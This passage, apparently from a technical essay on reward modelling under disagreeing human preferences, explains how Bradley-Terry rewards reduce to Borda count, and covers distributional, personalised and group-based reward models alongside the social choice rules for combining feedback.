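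Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry model trained on such data ranks the responses by Borda count, provided the data cover every pair equally often. Borda count is a voting rule that gives a response one point for each rival a voter places below it. The average points are:

- A: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2
- B: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4
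- C: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

B therefore gets the highest reward, although 60% of people prefer A to B.

### Why the scores follow Borda count

At the best fit, the slope of the loss with respect to each response's score is zero. For the Bradley-Terry model, this means that each response's predicted win rates against its rivals add up to the same total as its actual win rates. Response A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% of those with C, so its total is 1.2, which is also its number of Borda points. A higher score always gives a higher predicted total, so the response with more Borda points has the higher score.

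If we set the score of C to 0, the solution gives A about 1.24 and B about 1.55. The model then predicts that 58% of people would choose B over A, but only 40% do. More data won't correct this, because no set of three scores can reproduce all three proportions.

Nobody ranks C first, but including it changes which response scores highest. Without C, the data would show only that A beats B 60% of the time, and the model would score A higher. With C in the data, B gains more than A because it beats C every time. The result also depends on how often each pair appears. If the data compared A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs, A and B would tie, and comparing them more often than that would put A ahead. A developer can therefore change which response scores highest by changing which pairs people see.

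People can also change the result by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 60% who like A best claim to prefer C to B, B drops to 0.8 points and C rises to 1.0, so A wins with an unchanged 1.2.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model, such as a person's identity, the instructions she received, or passing influences on her judgment. The theorem therefore also covers a single person whose answers depend on something missing from the data.

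### How much do people care?

Rankings don't show how strongly people feel. Here is one set of utilities that would produce the rankings above:

| Response | The 60% | The 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4.4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

Response A has the highest average utility. But if we double the utilities for the 40%, B's average rises to 6.4 and becomes the highest. Doubling them doesn't change anyone's ranking, so the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in general, no method can recover the order of average utilities from pooled comparisons of this kind, even with unlimited data.

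They give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Suppose including this information raises utility by 20 for the 20% of students who need it and lowers it by 1 for everyone else. Average utility rises by 3.2, but users prefer the answer without the information in 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to leave it out.

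The learned scores do rank responses by average utility if each person's departures from the average are independent draws from the same distribution for every response, and that distribution meets mild conditions. Ordinary comparison noise might fit this description, but departures caused by a group's dislike of long answers don't.

Asking people for ratings instead of comparisons only partly helps. A regression on ratings converges to the average rating, but a 7 from one person may not mean the same as a 7 from another. Any average therefore depends on how people's scales are converted into one another. A common choice is to rescale each person's utilities so that her worst option gets 0 and her best gets 1. With the numbers in the table, A then averages 0.60 and B averages 0.64, so B wins again. This rescaling treats the gap between best and worst as equally important for everyone, which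 seems wrong if one person is choosing between fonts and another between medical treatments.

Borda count also uses an exchange rate. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it equals the result of replacing each person's utility for a response with its percentile among all the responses, then averaging across people. It therefore gives less weight to extreme feelings than average utility does. This is bad for the students who need the grant, but it protects everyone else from a small group with very intense preferences.

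Echenique and colleagues connect the problem to Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of conditions for efficiency and fairness. They cite d'Aspremont and Gevers, who in 1977 traced the impossibility to the assumption that utilities can't be compared between people. If we allow such comparisons, average utility becomes a possible rule, but we have to justify the comparisons with something other than people's choices.

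### A distribution of scores for each response

A developer can at least find out where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the model gives each response a range of possible utilities instead of a single score. In one version, response a has a mean μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a), and

P(a chosen over b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b))/√(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)).

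This is the probit likelihood of Chu and Ghahramani's Gaussian process model, except that the noise now depends on the options, as Thurstone's more general cases already allowed. The standard deviation σ is different from a Gaussian process's posterior uncertainty, which shrinks as answers accumulate. If people really disagree about a response, σ stays large however much data the developer collects.

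A second version gives each response a probability for each of several evenly spaced utility values. It can fit the mortgage example perfectly if A has utility 3 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, B always has utility 2, and C always has utility 1. Then A beats each of the others 60% of the time and B always beats C, as in the data. The model correctly shows that A is divisive. It still can't determine A's average utility, because replacing the 3 with a 10 would fit equally well, and it doesn't show which people like A.

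Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. Some raters had been instructed to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, but the data given to the reward model didn't include which instruction applied. They then used jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. A cautious version scored each response by the 1st percentile of its predicted score distribution.

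| Training data | Model | Harmful answer preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both | Mean and variance, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both | Fixed utility values | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Fixed utility values, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

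Using the distributions alone made results slightly worse. The improvement came from cautiously judging each response by the low end of its distribution, which is low when a response is very helpful by one standard but harmful by the other. The models could also be used to detect that the data mixed two standards. In the mean-and-variance version, the responses explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data.

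This was a conflict between two sets of instructions, and caution was clearly the right way to settle it. Caution isn't always right when people have different tastes. In the mortgage example, a cautious score would rule out A because 40% of people dislike it, even though it is the favourite of the other 60%.

### Fixing the scale with two thresholds

Like any utility learned from comparisons, the mean-and-variance model has no fixed origin or scale. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) fixes both by adding two labels to each response. One records whether the response's utility exceeds a low threshold and the other whether it exceeds a high one, which amounts to rating the response bad, normal or good.

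Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 69% of people place a response above the first and 31% place it above the second, a normal distribution fitted to those shares has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 1. If the shares for another response are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0.5 but the standard deviation is almost 2, so the response is equally good on average but much more divisive. One threshold sets the zero point of the scale, much as the option of staying in her present home does for an apartment hunter. A second threshold also sets the unit, provided that everyone means the same thing by "good".

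Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four data sets in which several annotators had judged each pair. Among three-billion-parameter models trained on one of these sets, MultiPref, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model was 71.7% accurate on RewardBench, a standard test. A mean-and-variance model without thresholds scored 73.2%, and versions with thresholds scored between 78.4% and 82.1%. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, one of the versions with thresholds scored 58.2%, slightly below the ordinary model's 59.3%.

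It's hard to attribute the gains to the thresholds themselves. The labels came from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek language models acting as judges, rather than from people, so the new model may simply have learned from a better one. An ordinary reward model trained with the same extra labels would have been a useful comparison. If the labels come from a single judge, they also carry no direct information about how much people disagree.

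### A hidden variable for each person

None of these models can distinguish a user who likes long answers from one who doesn't. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives each user a hidden vector z and learns a reward r(response, z). An encoder network takes a few of the user's comparisons and outputs a Gaussian distribution over z. A second network scores the response using a sample of z from this distribution. Both networks are trained to predict the same user's choices in other comparisons, and the encoder is penalised if its distribution is far from a prior shared by all users.

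Houlsby and colleagues had done much the same with Gaussian processes, by giving each user their own weights on a set of shared functions. The new model can combine z and the response in more complicated ways. It also handles a new user with a single pass through the encoder, whereas the older method must compute a posterior for that user's weights.

Poddar and colleagues built simulated users from UltraFeedback, a data set that scores responses on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Each simulated user cared about just one quality:

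| Model | Two kinds of user | Four kinds of user |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 49.8% | 53.5% |
| Distributional preference learning | 49.6% | 52.9% |
| Hidden variable | 74.8% | 61.5% |

The gap is large because the test excluded pairs on which all users agreed. With two kinds of user, any model that ignores the user is then right only about half the time. Real people agree about many responses, so an improvement on the rest would raise overall accuracy by much less. Still, the encoder identified what a user cared about from a handful of answers. In a simulated navigation task, choosing the questions by information gain, as BALD does, gave the same performance with half as many questions.

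Poddar and colleagues also had trouble comparing utilities between people. The learned rewards had very different scales for different values of z, which made it difficult to train one policy for everyone. We would expect this with consistent simulated users, because larger reward gaps always fit error-free answers better. They therefore replaced a response's reward with the average probability that this user would prefer it to other responses. In effect, each user's rewards become her own Borda scores, so everyone's lie between 0 and 1. This stabilises training, but it doesn't show that two users with the same score care equally.

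### Groups and the worst-off

Mixture models place people in groups and fit a reward function to each group, as Abbasnejad's model did for communities. A developer who can train only one policy then has to combine the group rewards. MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method by Chakraborty and colleagues, trains the policy to make the worst-off group as well off as possible.

In the utility table, the lowest utility in either group is 0 for A, 4 for B and 0 for C, so this rule chooses B. The rule protects a minority from being outvoted or outweighed. But a group of 1% counts as much as a group of 99%, and splitting off a small group with unusual tastes can change the result.

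The worst-group rule also needs more information than an average does. If we add 10 to all the utilities of the 40%, every response's average rises by 4, so A still has the highest average. But the 60% are now the worst-off group whichever response we choose, so the worst-group rule chooses A instead of B. Both methods require a one-unit gain to mean the same for everyone, but the worst-group rule also requires a common zero point so that we can tell who is worse off. Comparisons don't provide one.

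*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of users in the reinforcement learning step. The standard method samples several responses to a prompt and measures each one's reward relative to the mean and standard deviation of that batch. The personalized version instead uses the mean and standard deviation of all past rewards for the user's group. Suppose a group that is hard to please has an average reward of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A response with a reward of 0.5 then counts as two standard deviations above the group's average, even if the other responses in the batch received the same reward.

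They tested this on film ratings from about 6,000 people, where a language model had to pick the film a person watched next:

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Poddar and colleagues' hidden variable | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| Rewards relative to the group's history | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

The last two methods were almost equally accurate overall, but with the hidden variable, accuracy for some groups lagged much further behind the rest. In another test in the same paper, the standard method scored 63.8% and the new method 65.8%, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. When Wang and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, the gain disappeared.

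They argue that the standard method favours the majority by treating everyone's rewards as interchangeable. But in their formula, each batch contains responses for one prompt and one user preference, so the method never compares a minority user's rewards with a majority user's. The advantage may come from something else, such as a more stable baseline that still gives a useful signal when all the responses in a batch are good.

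### Learning a new person's preferences from a few examples

Grouping people in advance doesn't help with someone who fits none of the groups. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict a person's next answer from a few of her comparisons, without retraining. Birlutiu and colleagues' common prior had the same purpose for hearing-aid users, with each new person's answers updating a prior learned from earlier people. The transformer also learns how to do the updating.

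Sun and colleagues argue that a model given only people's choices cannot adapt correctly to people unlike those in the training data. Their proof applies to a simplified transformer that averages a person's answers and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix. The average is a nonlinear function of the person's true weights, so no fixed matrix can recover those weights for everyone. This limit comes more from the architecture than from choices, because an ordinary fit to enough of one person's answers would recover her weights if her errors followed the Bradley-Terry formula.

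They add response times, using a decision model like that of Echenique and colleagues. Noisy evidence builds up at an average rate v, the utility difference, until the total reaches 1/2 or −1/2. If we count a choice of the first option as 1 and a choice of the second as −1, the averages are

average choice = tanh(v/2) and average time = tanh(v/2)/(2v).

Dividing the first by the second gives 2v, so the curved part cancels. The times are most useful when choices are nearly certain. Raising v from 4 to 6 increases the chance of choosing the better option only from 98.2% to 99.8%, but shortens the average time by 31%. A Gaussian process model from 2011 used similar information, from people's reports of how strongly they preferred an option.

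In a food experiment with 42 participants, the transformer was given 16 examples from people outside the training data and then predicted further choices. Including response times raised its accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5%. The participants had already rated every food, and the model received those ratings as features, so it had a lot of information about their tastes before the first comparison. In simulations with people like those in the training data, however, including response times lowered the simplified transformer's accuracy from 93.6% to 87.8%.

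### Response times without names

Echenique and colleagues tested their method of estimating a crowd's average utility on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller payment today and $10 later. They first estimated each person's preferences separately and averaged the results. They then checked how well their method and Bradley-Terry could recover this average without a record of who made each choice. With 5,000 choices, the direction of their estimate had a similarity of about 0.998 to the target, where 1 is a perfect match. The Bradley-Terry estimate levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. As the theory predicts, more data didn't remove its remaining error, though the error hardly mattered in this experiment.

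Assuming everyone has the same decision threshold makes the average well defined, but that average may not be the one we want. A person might choose a font in half a second and take a week to decide whether to move closer to her mother. The speed of a decision shows how clear the choice was to her, not necessarily how much it matters.

### When does diversity help?

Disagreement can help a model that learns about many people at once, though it is a problem for a single score. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, studies rewards that consist of shared features multiplied by personal weights, as in Houlsby and colleagues' model. Kang analyzes the total reward users lose while the system learns to give each of them their best response. He proves that this total stays below a fixed limit, however long the system runs, if users' weights are diverse enough to reveal every feature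 that could change someone's best response. If they aren't, the loss keeps growing at least as fast as the logarithm of time, according to the paper's second theorem.

For existing users, the diversity condition seems less restrictive than it sounds. Kang also assumes that the possible reward functions form a compact family, that scores change continuously, and that each user's best response outscores the second-best by some minimum margin. Under these assumptions, two candidate reward functions that give every user almost identical scores also recommend the same responses, so the diversity condition always holds and the slow case can't occur. Kang's theorem for data collected in advance gets its fast rate from these assumptions, without a diversity condition.

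Diversity among past clients matters more clearly when the agent advises a new one. Suppose one shared function describes location, another describes space, and every past client gave them equal weight. The agent can learn only the sum of the two functions from their choices. It can serve these clients perfectly but can't advise a new client who cares only about location. If past clients had weighted the functions differently, the agent could have learned each one separately.

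Kang's main simulation used ten users with ten-dimensional weights and satisfied the diversity condition, so it didn't test what happens when that condition fails. In a second simulation, with data collected in advance, the loss fell roughly exponentially with the amount of data for 10, 50 and 100 users. Kang also notes that experiments on personalisation have had mixed results. Some showed clear gains, but Rezk and colleagues (2025) found that models without personalisation often did as well or better.

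### Preferences stated in the prompt

When users say what kind of answer they want, their preference is no longer hidden. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models account for these stated preferences. The benchmark has 1,097 instances, each with four responses to the same task that differ in features such as formality, length and technical detail. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that makes it the most suitable of the four, plus two paraphrases. In one instance about armed robbery, the short formal answer best fits a request for a precise legal definition, while the long casual one best fits a request to explain the term at a workshop for teenagers.

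The best of 24 reward models picked the right response from a pair 70.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best model at picking one of four was right 49.3% of the time, against 25% for guessing. That model, a large language model that ranked all four responses at once, gave the same ranking for all three wordings of a prompt only 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the best model on pairs.

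Zhou and Li used language models for the prompts and responses, and people checked a random 20% of the instances. The benchmark measures whether a reward model follows a stated style preference, not whether it handles disagreement. A model could get every instance right and still average the preferences of users who ask the same question in the same words. But the low scores suggest that asking users to describe their tastes won't be enough with reward models like these.

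### Who decides?

Even a perfect model of everyone's preferences leaves open what the chatbot should say. With the original utilities in the mortgage example, the result depends on the rule:

| Rule | Choice | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average utility | A | How one person's gain compares with another's |
| Average after rescaling everyone from 0 to 1 | B | Each person's utilities on her own scale |
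| Borda count | B | Rankings |
| Majority vote between each pair | A | Rankings |
| Best result for the worst-off group | B | Who is worse off |
| Personalisation | A for 60%, B for 40% | Which group each user belongs to |

Average utility takes the size of each gain and loss into account, so a large benefit to a few people can outweigh a small loss to many. This is its main attraction in the grant example, but also its main danger, because people can exaggerate how much they care, and someone has to decide how to weigh one person's utility against another's.

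Voting rules don't need an exchange rate, and people have studied their faults for centuries. Poddar and colleagues cite Conitzer and colleagues (2024), who argue that social choice theory, the study of such rules, should inform how AI developers combine feedback. Ordinary training already applies one of these rules, even though nobody chose it. If a developer chooses a rule openly, others can at least object to it. But every rule has weaknesses. The result of a Borda count depends on which other responses are in the data, and majority votes can form a cycle with no overall winner.

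Researchers measure the cost of using choices alone by distortion, which is the best possible average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves, in the worst case. Echenique and colleagues cite a lower bound by Gölz and colleagues (2025):

distortion ≥ (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

Here β measures how consistently people choose. If β is 5, a person picks the better of two options 99.3% of the time when their utilities differ by 1, and the bound is about 2.5. So even with unlimited comparisons, a method may achieve only 40% of the best average utility. If β is 10, the bound is 5. The worst case gets worse as people choose more consistently, because their choices provide less information about how strongly they feel.

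According to Echenique and colleagues, Nash learning from human feedback has the best worst-case guarantee. It looks for a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons. In the mortgage example, it always chooses A. When majority preferences form a cycle, it chooses at random among the responses in the cycle. The guarantee is for the least favourable population, so a different method might do better on an ordinary one. Adding response times would reduce the distortion to 1, the ideal value, but only if everyone has the same decision threshold.

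Personalisation avoids most of this conflict. In the mortgage example, the average utility is 8 if each group gets its favourite, compared with 6 if everyone gets A. There is also little reason to give answers of the same length to people who want different lengths. But a new user has to get some default until the system has inferred her tastes, and she may find it hard to notice if it puts her in the wrong group. Wang and colleagues recommend letting users see and change their group or opt out. They also warn that personalised answers can reinforce people's existing views and make targeted misinformation easier.

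Personalisation can't settle disagreements about answers that affect other people. If a user wants help harassing a neighbour, the neighbour's preferences matter too, even though the neighbour never took part in a comparison. Someone still has to decide which choices to leave to the user and whose preferences count for the rest.
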